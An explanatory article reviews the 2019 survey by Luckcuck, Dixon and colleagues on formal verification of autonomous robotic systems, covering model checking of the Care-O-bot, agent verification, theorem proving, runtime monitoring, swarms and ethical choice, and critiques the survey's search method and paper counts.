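# The 2019 survey of formal specification and verification of autonomous robotic systems by Clare Dixon and colleagues

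## What it means to verify a robot, and how the survey came about

In September 2019 the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 41-page review of how researchers had used mathematics to state what a robot must do and check that it does. Its authors, in order, were Matt Luckcuck, Marie Farrell, Louise Dennis, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher, all then in the computer science department at the University of Liverpool. They had posted a preprint in June 2018 and revised it in May 2019. Funding came from UK Research and Innovation and three British research hubs on robotics and AI in hazardous environments (FAIR-SPACE, ORCA and RAIN).

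Luckcuck and Farrell contributed equally to the survey and Dixon is listed fourth of five, so the findings should be credited to all five. Dixon was a professor of computer science at Liverpool until June 2020, then moved to the University of Manchester. Dixon researches robot verification and automated proof in temporal logics, and has sat on the British Standards Institution's robotics committee.

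Luckcuck and colleagues define an autonomous robotic system as a machine that uses artificial intelligence, has a physical presence and interacts with the real world. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and robots that help in the home. Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. A formal specification describes a system, or a property it must have, in a language with an exact meaning. Formal verification means showing mathematically that a model or a program has such a property. In a 2020 talk called *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon said that verifiers ask "Are we building the system right?", while "Are we building the right system?" is a question for validation, which includes trials with users.

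### Why testing covers only some behaviours

Engineers mostly check machines by trying them out, either for real or in simulation, and for many machines that is enough. Simulation also lets engineers look at situations that would rarely turn up in the field. Luckcuck and colleagues didn't object to either practice, but they argued that tests take time and that any set of them covers only part of the program's state space (all the situations the program could get into). Tests therefore can't support a reliable claim about the whole program. Field tests can also injure people and break the robot.

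Suppose a home robot reacts to four things: whether the television is on, whether someone is on the sofa, whether the fridge door is open and whether the doorbell is ringing. That makes 16 combinations at any one moment, and about 1.1 trillion different histories over ten successive moments. That is too many to test, so testing could miss a history in which the doorbell rings at a moment that causes trouble.

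### The Care-O-bot and the fridge door

The University of Hertfordshire has a "robot house", an ordinary suburban house near Hatfield fitted with sensors. One of its robots is a Care-O-bot, a commercially available "robot butler" from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA. It has an arm, a tray, coloured lights, a touchscreen and a speech synthesiser. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues (2014) formally checked the rules that governed this robot's decisions.

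The rules form 31 behaviours, each with preconditions and a list of actions. The fridge alert, for instance, requires that the door has been open for more than 30 seconds and that a flag showing whether the robot has already alerted the user is false. When both preconditions hold and the behaviour runs, the robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and announces that the fridge door is open. It then clears three old goals, offers the person some choices on the screen and sets the flag to true.

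The robot runs only one behaviour at a time. Each behaviour has a priority from 0 to 90, and the robot chooses the eligible one with the highest priority. Answering the doorbell has priority 70, the fridge alert 60, going to the kitchen 40 and sleeping 10. A more urgent behaviour can interrupt some behaviours, such as going to the kitchen, but the fridge alert runs to the end once it starts.

To check any of this, Dixon and colleagues first turned the rules, by hand, into a state-transition system, a model made of the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A state here is a snapshot of all the variables, including where the robot is, the colour of its light, which behaviour is running and how far it has got, and whether the fridge is open. Where the next state depends on the outside world, the model allows every possibility, so the doorbell may start or stop ringing at any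 moment. A run of the robot is a path through the system. The finished model had 130,593 reachable states, far fewer than a trillion histories, because many histories lead to the same state. What can happen next depends only on the current state, so software can cover every history by exploring the states.

The property to check also needs an exact form, so the researchers wrote it in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. Their version treats time as an endless sequence of moments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has the usual "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒), plus operators for time. For a statement A, □A ("always A") holds at moment *i* when A holds at every moment *k* ≥ *i*, and ◇A ("eventually A") holds at moment *i* when A holds at some moment *k* ≥ *i*. Either operator can be defined using the other, since "always A" means the same as "not eventually not A".

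The first version of the fridge property was:

```
□((fridge_freezer_on ∧ ¬goal_fridge_user_alerted) ⇒
   ◇(location = livingroom ∧ ◇ say = fridge_door_open))
```

The variable `fridge_freezer_on` is true when the fridge door is open. So the formula means: at every moment, if the door is open and the robot hasn't yet alerted the user, then eventually the robot will be in the living room, and then or later it will announce that the door is open. The second version adds one condition, that the robot's scheduler has picked the alert as the behaviour to run. With P standing for the condition before the arrow in the first formula, and Q for the outcome after it, the second formula is:

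```
□((P ∧ schedule = schedule_alert_fridge_door) ⇒ Q)
```

### What the model checker found

Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a model to see whether a property holds. Dixon explained the method in a 2015 tutorial, *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*. The software negates the property and builds from the result a small machine that accepts exactly the runs on which the property is false. It then combines this machine with the model and looks for a path through both. Any such path is a counterexample, a run that breaks the property, and the software can return it. If there is no such path, the property holds on every run of the model, including the infinitely long ones.

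Dixon's toy example in the same tutorial is a robot that starts outside the kitchen and goes there only when someone sends it. The property "eventually the robot is in the kitchen" fails, and the counterexample is a run where nobody ever sends it.

With the Care-O-bot model, a program called NuSMV took 11.1 seconds on a desktop computer to find that the first fridge formula is false, and 12.3 seconds to find that the second is true. Dixon and colleagues had expected both results. The first fails because an open fridge makes the alert eligible but doesn't guarantee that it runs. The preconditions of something more urgent, such as answering the doorbell, may hold at the same time, and the robot will do that instead. In the second formula the scheduler has already picked the alert, and since nothing can interrupt it, the announcement must follow. (They made the timed runs with counterexamples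 switched off, so this explanation comes from the rules and not from a printed trace.)

A single ring of the doorbell would not make the first formula false, because "eventually" allows any amount of delay. The robot could answer the door and then deal with the fridge. The announcement would fail to come only if something stranger happened, such as the doorbell ringing forever, or the fridge door swinging shut while the robot was busy and staying shut. The model allows both, and Dixon pointed out that in it somebody could press the doorbell at every moment. Whether the failed check counts as a defect in the robot therefore depends on which events one considers realistic in the house.

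The same group had already run into this. Their earlier model of the same robot included a person who did one thing at a time, and it assumed that the doorbell never rang. Only one behaviour could therefore become eligible at a time, and the model ignored priorities and interruptions. Dixon and colleagues found that they could not prove any of the old model's proven properties in the new one. The earlier proofs had depended on the assumptions about the person and the doorbell; the robot's rules had not become worse.

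They checked seven properties, of which three held. Two of the failures contrast with the fridge example. If the person presses "go to kitchen" on the screen, the robot may never reach the kitchen. It may not get there even if the scheduler picks the kitchen behaviour, because that behaviour is interruptible and a more urgent one may cut it short.

### State explosion, and what the model left out

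A model checker has to account for every reachable state, and the number of states grows very quickly as a model becomes more detailed. Each new true-or-false variable can double it. Seventeen such variables have 131,072 combinations, about the number of states in the Care-O-bot model, and twenty more would multiply that by about a million. Researchers call this growth state explosion. It can make model checking impossible, so in practice they have to decide what to leave out of the model.

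Timing was one of the details the model simplified. The rules contain many short waits, and Dixon and colleagues left out delays and timing conditions of 60 seconds or less, including the requirement that the fridge door be open for 30 seconds. One behaviour, an invitation to watch television together, depends on an hour having passed, which they recorded in 15-minute steps. Five-minute steps would have been more accurate but would have made the model bigger. The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot that mentioned the fridge a week later would satisfy it. Some temporal logics can express deadlines, but Dixon warned that more expressive logics usually make the checking harder.

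The model also has no person in it, so the sofa can become occupied and the fridge can open with nobody in the house. Dixon suggested tying the sofa and fridge sensors to a person's location in a later version.

The check covered the layer of software that makes decisions, but not the layer that drives the wheels. In the model, the trip to the living room is a single step that always succeeds, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that gets stuck on a rug. Dixon and colleagues deliberately left this out because they thought formal verification belongs at the level of decisions, and they wanted to combine it with experiments with real people in the house.

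The exercise turned up one small bug in the robot, a wrongly set flag, but Dixon reported that this came from reading through the behaviours, not from the model checker. The modelling still deserves some credit, since it required reading the rules very closely. But the properties checked were mostly about how the scheduling works, and Dixon said it would have been better to check requirements on what the robot should do for its user. The second fridge formula, for example, comes close to restating the rule that nothing interrupts a fridge alert.

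A proof about a model also depends on how accurately the model represents the robot. Dixon said it took a lot of work with the Hertfordshire developers to understand how the robot executes its rules, and the group only learned afterwards that behaviours of equal priority can interrupt each other. The group had also knowingly simplified how the robot chooses between such behaviours. The robot picks one at random, while the model always picks the same one, because representing the random choice would have made the model grow exponentially.

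The hand-made model could also have contained copying errors. Paul Gainer, an undergraduate supervised by Dixon and Ullrich Hustadt, wrote a program that translates the robot's rules into NuSMV's input language automatically, and described it in a dissertation, *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*. All seven properties gave the same results as before. This is decent evidence against copying errors in the original translation, but weaker evidence that the model matches the robot, because Gainer had studied the hand-made version closely and could have repeated its misunderstandings.

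### The surveys that already existed

By 2018 there were many studies like the Care-O-bot one, using different robots, logics and tools, but newcomers had no single place to look them up. Surveys of related subjects existed, and Luckcuck and colleagues explained why none of them was sufficient.

Weyns and colleagues had reviewed formal methods for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour as conditions change, but many robots don't need to do that. Rouff and colleagues had covered swarms, groups of robots that work together, and had concluded that no single formal language suited all the problems that swarms raise. Their review was closer to the subject of the 2019 survey, but it was narrower and by then rather old. A survey of safety-critical robotics had named seven areas that need work if robots are to operate safely around people, including formal verification, simulating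 the physical environment and gathering evidence for certification.

The fourth survey, by Nordmann and colleagues, found 137 modelling languages designed specially for robotics. Most of that work isn't formal in the sense used here. The languages help engineers describe a robot's components and generate code, but they don't necessarily give the descriptions a meaning exact enough for proof. Luckcuck and colleagues nonetheless credited the survey with influencing the depth and organisation of their own review.

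Dixon and her four colleagues said they knew of no survey of the recent literature on formal specification and verification that covered every kind of autonomous robotic system. Systematic reviews normally list the tools and approaches in a field without explaining them at length, but the group wanted theirs to teach the subject to newcomers as well.

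## How the survey chose and classified its papers

Luckcuck and colleagues asked three research questions. The first was what makes it hard to formally specify and verify the behaviour of autonomous robotic systems. The second was which languages, tools and approaches researchers were using to deal with those difficulties. The third was what limits these methods had and whether anyone was developing ways around them. Much of the answer to the second question consists of counts, which depend on which papers the group found and how they sorted them.

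### The search

On 21 May 2018, Dixon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for formal modelling, formal specification and formal verification of "(autonomous) robotic systems". They checked the first five pages of results and considered only papers from 2007 onwards. They examined 156 papers and judged 63 to be in scope. These 63 form the core set, and the survey's counts are meant to cover only these papers.

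The survey included only papers on systems that would eventually have some physical effect on the world. The systems could have any degree of autonomy, from robots under human remote control to robots that make their own decisions. The survey covered the software that controls robots and excluded mechanics and materials. It also excluded techniques based on systems of differential equations, except as part of a hybrid approach, which combines the separate steps of a program with continuous motion.

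They then followed up citations from the core papers, a practice called snowballing. They discuss the papers they found this way but don't count them. One of these is *The fridge door is open*, a study of the Care-O-bot robot by Dixon and colleagues, though the core set does include two other papers on the same robot by many of the same people.

### Languages and approaches

The survey classifies papers by formalism and by approach. A formalism is a language for describing a robot or a property, and an approach is a way of using formalisms to show that the property holds. Luckcuck and colleagues compared formalisms to kinds of brick and approaches to kinds of building. In the Care-O-bot study, the formalisms were a state-transition system for the robot and temporal logic for the property, and the approach was model checking.

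State-transition systems and temporal logics are two of several families of formalism. Set-based languages, such as Z, use the mathematics of sets to describe a system's data. They handle complicated data well but are weak at describing behaviour. Process algebras describe components that run at the same time and interact through events. Ontologies define the vocabulary of a subject so that software can draw inferences from it. One of the core papers uses an ontology to help a household robot set a table.

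| What the authors counted | Papers in each category |
|---|---|
| Language describing the system | State-transition systems 33, logics 6, set-based languages 5, ontologies 4, process algebras 3, other 5 |
| Language stating the property | Temporal logics 27, other logics 5, process algebras 1, other 8 |
| Verification approach | Model checking 32, verifiable software frameworks 10, integrated formal methods 8, theorem proving 3, runtime monitoring 3 |

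A paper can count more than once, so the rows don't add up to 63. The first row has 56 entries and the second only 41. Some researchers model a system without stating any properties, or check it only for general faults such as deadlock, where every component is waiting for another. A few state properties without modelling the system, because they intend to monitor the real one.

### Model checking a pilotless aircraft

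The Care-O-bot study checked a model written by hand. Webster and colleagues checked the software for a pilotless aircraft without writing a model by hand. Certification bodies assume that an ordinary aircraft has a competent crew, so Webster and colleagues wanted to show that software in the pilot's role would follow the same rules as a pilot. They took these from the Civil Aviation Authority's rules and recommendations for civilian pilots in UK airspace, as Luckcuck and colleagues explained in the survey's first preprint.

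The software was a rational agent, a component that makes the high-level decisions from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so that people can inspect its reasons. Webster and colleagues wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents. They wrote the rules in temporal logic with an extra operator for belief. A made-up rule of this kind, with B(x) meaning that the agent believes x, would be:

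```
□(B(aircraft_head_on) ⇒ ◇ turn_right)
```

The formula means that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is coming head-on, it eventually turns right. The formula does not require the belief to be correct. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent never forms the belief, so the formula stays true even if the two aircraft collide.

Webster and colleagues used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a program model checker. Ordinary model checkers, such as SPIN or NuSMV, need a separate model of the robot. A program model checker symbolically executes the program itself and checks each possible execution against the property being verified, which avoids errors in copying the rules into a model. But AJPF was much slower. Verifying one property took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds with SPIN. The researchers then connected the verified agent to a flight simulator to observe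 the verified scenarios.

Ordinary model checking can take a lot of computing resources too. In one of the Care-O-bot papers in the core set, Webster and colleagues needed about 10,000 megabytes of memory for each safety property.

### Proving that a ground robot avoids obstacles

Theorem proving means building a formal proof of a property with software that checks each step. It doesn't require listing states, which helps with quantities that vary continuously. For example, a robot that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. A model checker like the one used on the Care-O-bot would need the speed divided into a finite number of values. In a theorem prover, *v* and *b* can remain symbols, so one proof can cover all their values.

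Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer applied theorem proving to a ground robot that navigates with the dynamic window algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly chooses among the speeds and directions the robot can reach in the next moment. They described the robot and the moving objects around it in differential dynamic logic, which can combine program steps with equations of motion. In this logic, [α]F means that F holds after every possible run of the program α. Safety claims in it typically have this shape:

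```
safe_start ⇒ [(control; motion)*] no_collision
```

The star means "repeat any number of times". So if the robot starts in a safe situation, it doesn't collide with anything, however many times it decides and moves.

Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the robot won't hit stationary or moving obstacles and keeps a sufficient distance from them. The prover carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, and the rest needed human guidance. In later work they made less conservative assumptions about driving and allowed for imperfect sensors. They also proved that the robot makes progress, which is worth proving separately because a robot could avoid driving into anything by never moving.

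Only two other core papers use theorem provers. One is about a control algorithm for a surgical robot, and the other is about the changing roles of robots in a team. Luckcuck and colleagues also discuss a formalisation of German overtaking rules in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, but the paper on it isn't in the core set.

### Monitoring a robot while it runs

Runtime monitoring compares a running system's behaviour with a formal specification. When they differ, the monitor can log the difference, warn the user or trigger corrective behaviour. The monitor is usually much simpler than the robot, so it is often easier to verify. It also checks what really happens, which helps with the reality gap, the difference between a model of the world and the world itself. However, runtime monitoring can't guarantee anything in advance.

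Huang and colleagues built a monitoring system called ROSRV for robots that run on ROS (the Robot Operating System), a popular framework in which a robot's programs run as separate "nodes" that communicate with one another. An engineer writes safety properties in ROSRV's specification language, and ROSRV generates C++ nodes that watch for violations. Neither ROS nor the robot's own programs need any changes. Their example was a rover called LandShark. They pointed out that they couldn't verify ROSRV, because that "would require a model of ROS itself".

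Monitors also have trouble with properties that say something must "eventually" happen. In another of the three core papers on monitoring, Falcone and colleagues describe a tool called RV-BIP. Because its monitors have checked only part of a run, they can return "currently true" or "currently false" as well as "true" or "false". The fridge property from the Care-O-bot study, for example, sets no deadline for the robot to report an open door. Until the robot does so, a monitor can return only "currently false", however long it runs.

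### Splitting up the check on a vehicle platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that travel close together under automatic control. Whether cars can join and leave it safely depends on what each car decides and on timing. Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check the agents' decisions and a model checker called Uppaal to check the timing in the same platoon. This is an example of integrated formal methods, which combine two or more formal methods, or a formal method and a less formal one, on one system.

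Luckcuck and colleagues report that the researchers kept the logic of beliefs and intentions separate from the logic of time because this made verification simpler. To verify the decisions, they ran AJPF on the Gwendolen agent that controls a car, using an environment that had no clock and allowed all the real behaviour and more. Any property that holds in this environment must therefore also hold for the real behaviour. To verify the timing, they modelled the whole system in Uppaal and replaced the agent with a simple state machine without a clock. The combined result therefore depends partly on how well each simplified part represents the real one. Kamali and colleagues later added a logic for reasoning about space.

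The core set includes eight integrated papers, but neither of the platoon papers. In one of the eight, Bonfè and colleagues interviewed medical professionals about surgical operations and turned the answers into a model of the goals a surgical robot should meet. They wrote each goal in temporal logic and checked the model with a solver. Luckcuck and colleagues found only tailor-made combinations like these, and no general method for integrating formal methods on robots. Tools in this area often can't read each other's models.

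### Frameworks with verification built in

The second-largest group of papers is about software frameworks that come with their own means of verification. In the BIP framework, for instance, an engineer builds a robot's software out of components. Each component is a small state-transition system with C or C++ code attached, and a tool called D-Finder checks the assembled model for deadlocks and other safety problems. Abdellatif and colleagues used BIP models to generate control software for a rover that had to drive to a target, take a picture and return. They then injected faults to test whether the software enforced the model's constraints.

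The ten papers in this group cover only four frameworks. Five are about BIP, two about Averest, two about FORMS, a reference model for self-adaptive systems, and one about LTLMoP, a mission-planning toolkit. Luckcuck and colleagues noted that most of the frameworks include their own model checker, and that it wasn't clear how effective these are in practice.

### Why model checking might lead

Luckcuck and colleagues thought model checking is popular because it is automatic, which makes it relatively easy to use, and because it is easy to explain to people with no background in formal methods, since checking every state resembles testing everything. They thought theorem proving is less popular because its tools are harder to master. In *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues also attributed this to the expert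 knowledge that theorem provers require.

Luckcuck and colleagues presented these explanations as conjectures, with phrases such as "we speculate" and "we believe". The explanations are plausible, but the survey contains no evidence about why anyone chose a method. Part of the argument is also circular. The authors suggested that temporal logics and state-transition systems may be popular because model checkers for them are popular and usable, and also that model checking is popular partly because many papers use temporal logic. Both could be true, since a language and its tools can spread together, but neither explains how they first became more popular than the alternatives.

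The survey's scope may also have reduced the number of theorem-proving papers it found. The survey focused on control software and set aside most work based on differential equations. Theorem provers like KeYmaera are especially useful for continuous motion, which that work often describes.

### How far to trust the counts

The search was shallow, since five pages of Google Scholar normally hold about 50 results per query, and the group can have looked at a few hundred results at most. Which papers appeared on those pages depended on Google's ranking. Some clearly relevant papers from the right years are missing from the core set, including the platoon papers and the later work by Mitsch and colleagues.

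Deciding which papers were in scope also took judgement. In the first preprint, Luckcuck and colleagues reported the same search date and the same 156 papers, but judged only 41 to be in scope, compared with 63 in the final version. The authors don't explain the change, but the extra 22 presumably came from reassessing the same results. The main finding stayed the same, as temporal logics and state-based descriptions were already the two largest groups in the preprint, with 13 and 12 papers.

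The authors discussed some of these weaknesses. As safeguards, they fixed the scope and research questions at the start, had two researchers analyse the search results in tandem, and used snowballing to make up for the date limits and Google's ranking. The first two are sensible, although the authors don't report how often the two researchers agreed. Snowballing improves the discussion but not the counts, which exclude the papers it found.

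The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues also contains some clerical errors. Its model-checking list includes the 2011 aircraft paper by Webster and colleagues twice, apparently because that paper used both SPIN and AJPF, so the 32 entries cover 31 papers. Two of those 31 are missing from the survey's own table of core papers. The list also omits two core papers that the text describes as using model checking, one on a surveillance robot and one on a team of wheeled robots. These errors are too small to affect the ranking.

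A larger problem is that 22 of the 63 core papers are not listed under any approach. Some contain only formal descriptions, such as one of football tactics for robot players. Others include verification, such as one on whether two driverless cars can evade a wrong-way driver. The core set therefore can't be split into one half that used model checking and another that used something else.

Going by the reference list, 11 of the 63 core papers share at least one author with the survey. Of the survey's five authors, Fisher co-wrote all 11, Dixon six and Dennis three. All 11 are in the model-checking list, where they make up more than a third of the 31 papers.

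This doesn't show that the group favoured its own papers. They had worked on this subject for years, so any reasonable search would have found a lot of their work. They also left the fridge paper and both platoon papers out of the core set, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had wanted to inflate their share. Without the group's 11 papers, model checking would still be the largest category, with 20 papers. Frameworks had ten, none of them written by the group.

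The counts for individual tools depend much more on the group's own papers. Members of the group co-wrote all four of the core papers that use AJPF, both of those that use NuSMV and three of the five that use SPIN. The four AJPF papers are therefore evidence that one network of collaborators preferred the tool, not that researchers elsewhere had adopted it.

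## The challenges and limitations the survey identified

Luckcuck and colleagues sorted the difficulties they found in the literature into five challenges. Two are external to the robot: modelling its physical environment, and producing enough evidence for certification bodies and the public. The other three are internal and come from building the robot around agents, using several robots together, and letting a robot adapt or reconfigure itself. Uncertainty and the mixing of unlike parts come up under several of the five but are not listed as separate challenges.

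### Modelling the robot's surroundings

A robot has only partial information about its surroundings. Its sensors have blind spots and can interfere with each other, its motors vary in performance, and its parts get damaged. Luckcuck and colleagues thought this complexity explained why few researchers had formally modelled a robot together with its environment, although researchers in the field agreed it was important.

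Some researchers assume a static world whose layout they know before the robot starts. This keeps the model small, but it rules out robots that map unknown buildings, and it ignores people and vehicles that move unpredictably. Others give the decision-making software ready-made statements, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and assume that another component can derive these from sensor data. Luckcuck and colleagues warned that the assumption of a static, known world often remains, unstated, in such models.

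A second approach uses probabilities. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a pilotless aircraft that looks for objects and takes them to a drop-off point. They ran small simulations to estimate probabilities and timings, and put the numbers into a model for PRISM, a model checker that handles probability. A made-up property for a model like this would be:

```
P>=0.95 [ F object_delivered ]
```

F means "eventually", so the property requires at least a 95% chance that the aircraft delivers the object at some point. The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. PRISM also can't explore events left out of the model, so an unforeseen situation can still cause problems.

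The third approach is to monitor the environment while the robot runs. In the Simplex architecture, for instance, a robot has an unverified advanced controller and a simpler, verified baseline controller. A decision module monitors the robot and hands control to the baseline controller if the advanced one is about to break a safety property. This lets engineers use navigation algorithms that are too complicated to verify. However, they must specify the unsafe situations in advance, and Luckcuck and colleagues considered a complete list extremely difficult to write. The switch must also happen early enough. If a robot needs two metres to stop and the monitor reacts one metre from a wall, the robot will still hit it.

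Monitoring can also show when an earlier proof no longer applies. Ferrando and colleagues built monitors that detect when the environment breaks the assumptions behind a verification result.

### The reality gap and the 33 bugs

All of these models differ from the real world, a problem known as the reality gap, so a result proved about a model may not hold for the real robot. Accounting for more hazards in the model helps only up to a point, because a robot that must allow for every conceivable hazard may be too restricted to do its job.

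Luckcuck and colleagues cited evidence that a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs that had occurred in field tests of a robot. They suggested that low-fidelity formal models of the environment might do similarly well.

The study they cited supports a weaker claim. Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017), in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, went through nearly 400 changes to the navigation software of an outdoor robot called Mana and collected 33 bugs that its developers had fixed. They ran the robot's real software in a simulator that at first had no inertia, no slippery ground and no forces between the wheels and the ground. (They later added inertia.)

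| Judgement | Bugs | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 11 | The researchers triggered these in the simulator |
| Reproducible in theory | 21 | 10 memory leaks, 1 array error, 4 bugs in a deleted function, 3 involving a sensor the simulator lacked, 3 involving an unrealistic configuration |
| Not reproducible | 1 | Mechanical vibration while turning on the spot |

The researchers reproduced a third of the bugs and judged that a simulation could in principle reproduce nearly all the rest. That judgement seems reasonable for memory leaks, which have little to do with physics. The researchers couldn't re-run more of the old bugs partly because the developers hadn't kept every version of the software or its configuration files.

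A 2020 follow-up on Oz, a farm robot, gives better evidence, because Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues compared simulation with the manufacturer's field tests. In simulation, they found most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused most failures, plus one that the field tests had missed. But the simulation could produce failures that would not happen in the real world.

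These results are encouraging for testing, but they don't transfer easily to proof. A simulation that finds most bugs is very useful. But a proof is supposed to exclude a whole class of failures, so a single missing detail, such as vibration during a turn, can make its conclusion false for the real robot. The simulator also ran Mana's own code, whereas many formal models replace the code with a simplified description.

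### Evidence for regulators and the public

In some industries, such as nuclear power and aerospace, a certification body decides whether a machine may operate. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, regulators care more about evidence that a machine is safe than about which method produced it. Developers are therefore free to use formal methods, but they have to work out which ones would produce convincing evidence, and regulators have to judge how reliable an unfamiliar method is. Regulators often want a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context under given assumptions. The argument has to cover the hardware, the software and the maintenance of both, so a proof about the software can supply only part of it.

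Home robots face weaker certification requirements, but people still have to trust them. A robot can be safe and still seem unfriendly or do something its owner didn't expect, and either could put people off using it. Driverless cars need both official approval and public trust. The survey cites a 2014 poll in Britain, the United States and Australia, in which most respondents expected large benefits from driverless cars but were also very worried about safety and security.

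This is why Luckcuck and colleagues favour rational agents, whose reasons people can inspect. If a robot swerves, an investigator can look up what the agent believed, what it was trying to do and which plan it chose. Luckcuck and colleagues linked this to Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder that stores a robot's sensor inputs and internal state. A rational agent could use such a record to explain its choices.

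Dennis and Fisher, who co-wrote the survey, had a stake in this argument because they helped to develop the Gwendolen language and the AJPF model checker for such agents. The argument is still fair, but it applies only to decisions. In a workshop talk, Fisher (2015) explained that verifying the agent establishes "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", but not what the system does. For example, an agent can have good reasons for deciding to brake, but the vehicle can still hit something because its brakes have failed.

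The survey also lists agents as the first internal challenge, although most of that part describes agents that researchers had already verified. Part of the difficulty is scale. For example, Podorozhny and colleagues checked negotiations between several agents, and their main problem was keeping the models small enough to analyse.

### When no option is ethical

Several research groups had built systems that filter a robot's possible actions and block the unethical ones. If every possible action is unethical, a system that only blocks actions can't help the robot choose. Luckcuck and colleagues criticized these systems because they "ignore the potential situation where no ethical choice is available", and said that the literature seemed to give this situation little thought.

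The survey's remark about a gap in the literature on ethics cites its own team's earlier work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). That paper also describes a language called ETHAN, developed in response to the gap. The survey's search terms didn't mention ethics, so the remark is more of an impression than a result of the search.

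An ETHAN agent ranks its available plans by ethical principles and chooses the least unethical one. The researchers used three emergencies involving a civilian pilotless aircraft: failed brakes, another aircraft flying erratically, and low fuel. Suppose the aircraft is running out of fuel and can land either on a busy road or in a field where it will be wrecked. If the principles treat harm to people as worse than damage to property, the agent should choose the field. The principles can also override the rules of the air when human life is at risk.

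The researchers then used AJPF to check the agent's choices. In simplified form, the property for any plan *p* is:

```
□(chosen(p) ⇒ ¬better_plan_available(p))
```

So the agent chooses a plan only when no ethically better one is available. In an earlier version of the work, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues described the result as showing that if the agent behaves unethically, it is because it has no more ethical option.

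This guarantee is useful, but it takes the ethical ranking as given. If somebody has ranked property above people, the agent will choose the road and the guarantee will still hold. It also covers only the plans available to the agent, so somebody may have overlooked a better one.

A robot's choice of action can also depend on the consequences it predicts. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a "governor" that predicts the likely outcome of each action and then uses a safety and ethics logic to choose an action. In their scenario, a robot tries to stop people from falling into a hole. If the governor wrongly predicts where a person will walk, it can apply its logic correctly and still let the person fall.

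Choosing the ranking remains an open problem. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argued in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking stakeholders about their values isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed answer. They called for more systematic research on which ethical properties a machine should have.

### Does a proof for ten robots hold for eleven?

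The second internal challenge comes from groups of robots. In a swarm, all the robots behave in the same way, while a team contains robots with different abilities or behaviours. In either case, engineers have to consider what each robot does and what the whole group does.

The number of states is the immediate problem. If each robot can be in any of *k* states, then *n* robots have *k*ⁿ combinations. Ten robots with five states each have 9,765,625. A counting abstraction reduces this by recording only how many robots are in each state, without recording which ones. The number of possibilities is then

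```
(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)
```

which is 1,001 for the same ten robots. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used this technique to check a swarm that forages for objects. It works because the robots are identical, so swapping two of them changes nothing. That isn't true of a rescue team with an aircraft to search, a wheeled robot to carry equipment and a tracked robot to clear obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues expected that each kind of robot in such a team might need a different formal method, which makes it harder to connect proofs about individual robots to a proof about the team.

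A counting abstraction makes a swarm of a given size easier to check, but it doesn't show that the result holds for other sizes, and experiments suggest that it may not. Winfield (2008) described a swarm that needed at least about five robots, working together, to reach a beacon. So "the swarm reaches the beacon" could be true of five robots and false of four.

Luckcuck and colleagues drew attention to a finding that a partial failure in a robot swarm could be worse than a total one, even though swarms have a reputation for coping with failures because many simple robots can replace one another. The finding comes from *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005), which used simulations and real robots to examine how a robot in a wirelessly connected swarm could fail. A robot whose wheels had stopped but whose electronics still worked anchored the swarm in place. The other robots presumably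 stayed near it because they still treated it as a working member, whereas a completely dead robot sends no signal for them to stay near.

In the beacon experiment, two robots lost their motors in this way and held the others back, but the eight working robots eventually pulled free. Winfield took this as a sign of very high fault tolerance, which is a fair reading of a single run. In *On fault tolerance and scalability of swarm robotic systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield later used reliability models and deliberate failures to challenge the common assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

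Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, addressed swarm size and robot failure together. They modelled the robots with templates that include faults and can generate a swarm of any size. They then asked whether every swarm with a share of faulty robots below some threshold would satisfy a given specification. For the class of systems they considered, their method always gives the right answer. They used it to find the threshold for the alpha algorithm, a simple rule that keeps a swarm together by making robots turn back when they lose contact with their neighbours. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, a follow-up by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, automated the search for the largest share of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate.

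This answers the question about eleven robots much better than checking one size after another. But the threshold applies only to the faults that somebody has put into the templates, so studies like Winfield and Nembrini's are still needed to find out how robots really fail.

### Robots that change themselves

A robot in deep space or on the ocean floor may have to deal with a broken part without human help. It may be self-adaptive, or it may be reconfigurable, meaning it chooses a new configuration when its requirements, surroundings or condition change. Either ability can invalidate a proof, because the running system may no longer be the one that was verified.

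One response is to verify the changes along with the rest of the system. Iftikhar and Weyns did this for a network of traffic cameras that organise themselves, without a central controller, when a traffic jam forms. They modelled the cameras as state machines with clocks and checked the self-adaptive behaviour with the Uppaal model checker. This approach covers only changes the designers anticipated.

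In another project, the same two researchers built a system that runs its verified models directly on a virtual machine and can swap one model for another during operation. The system then behaves as verified, provided the virtual machine executes the models correctly. They tried this on small wheeled robots that transported goods around a map.

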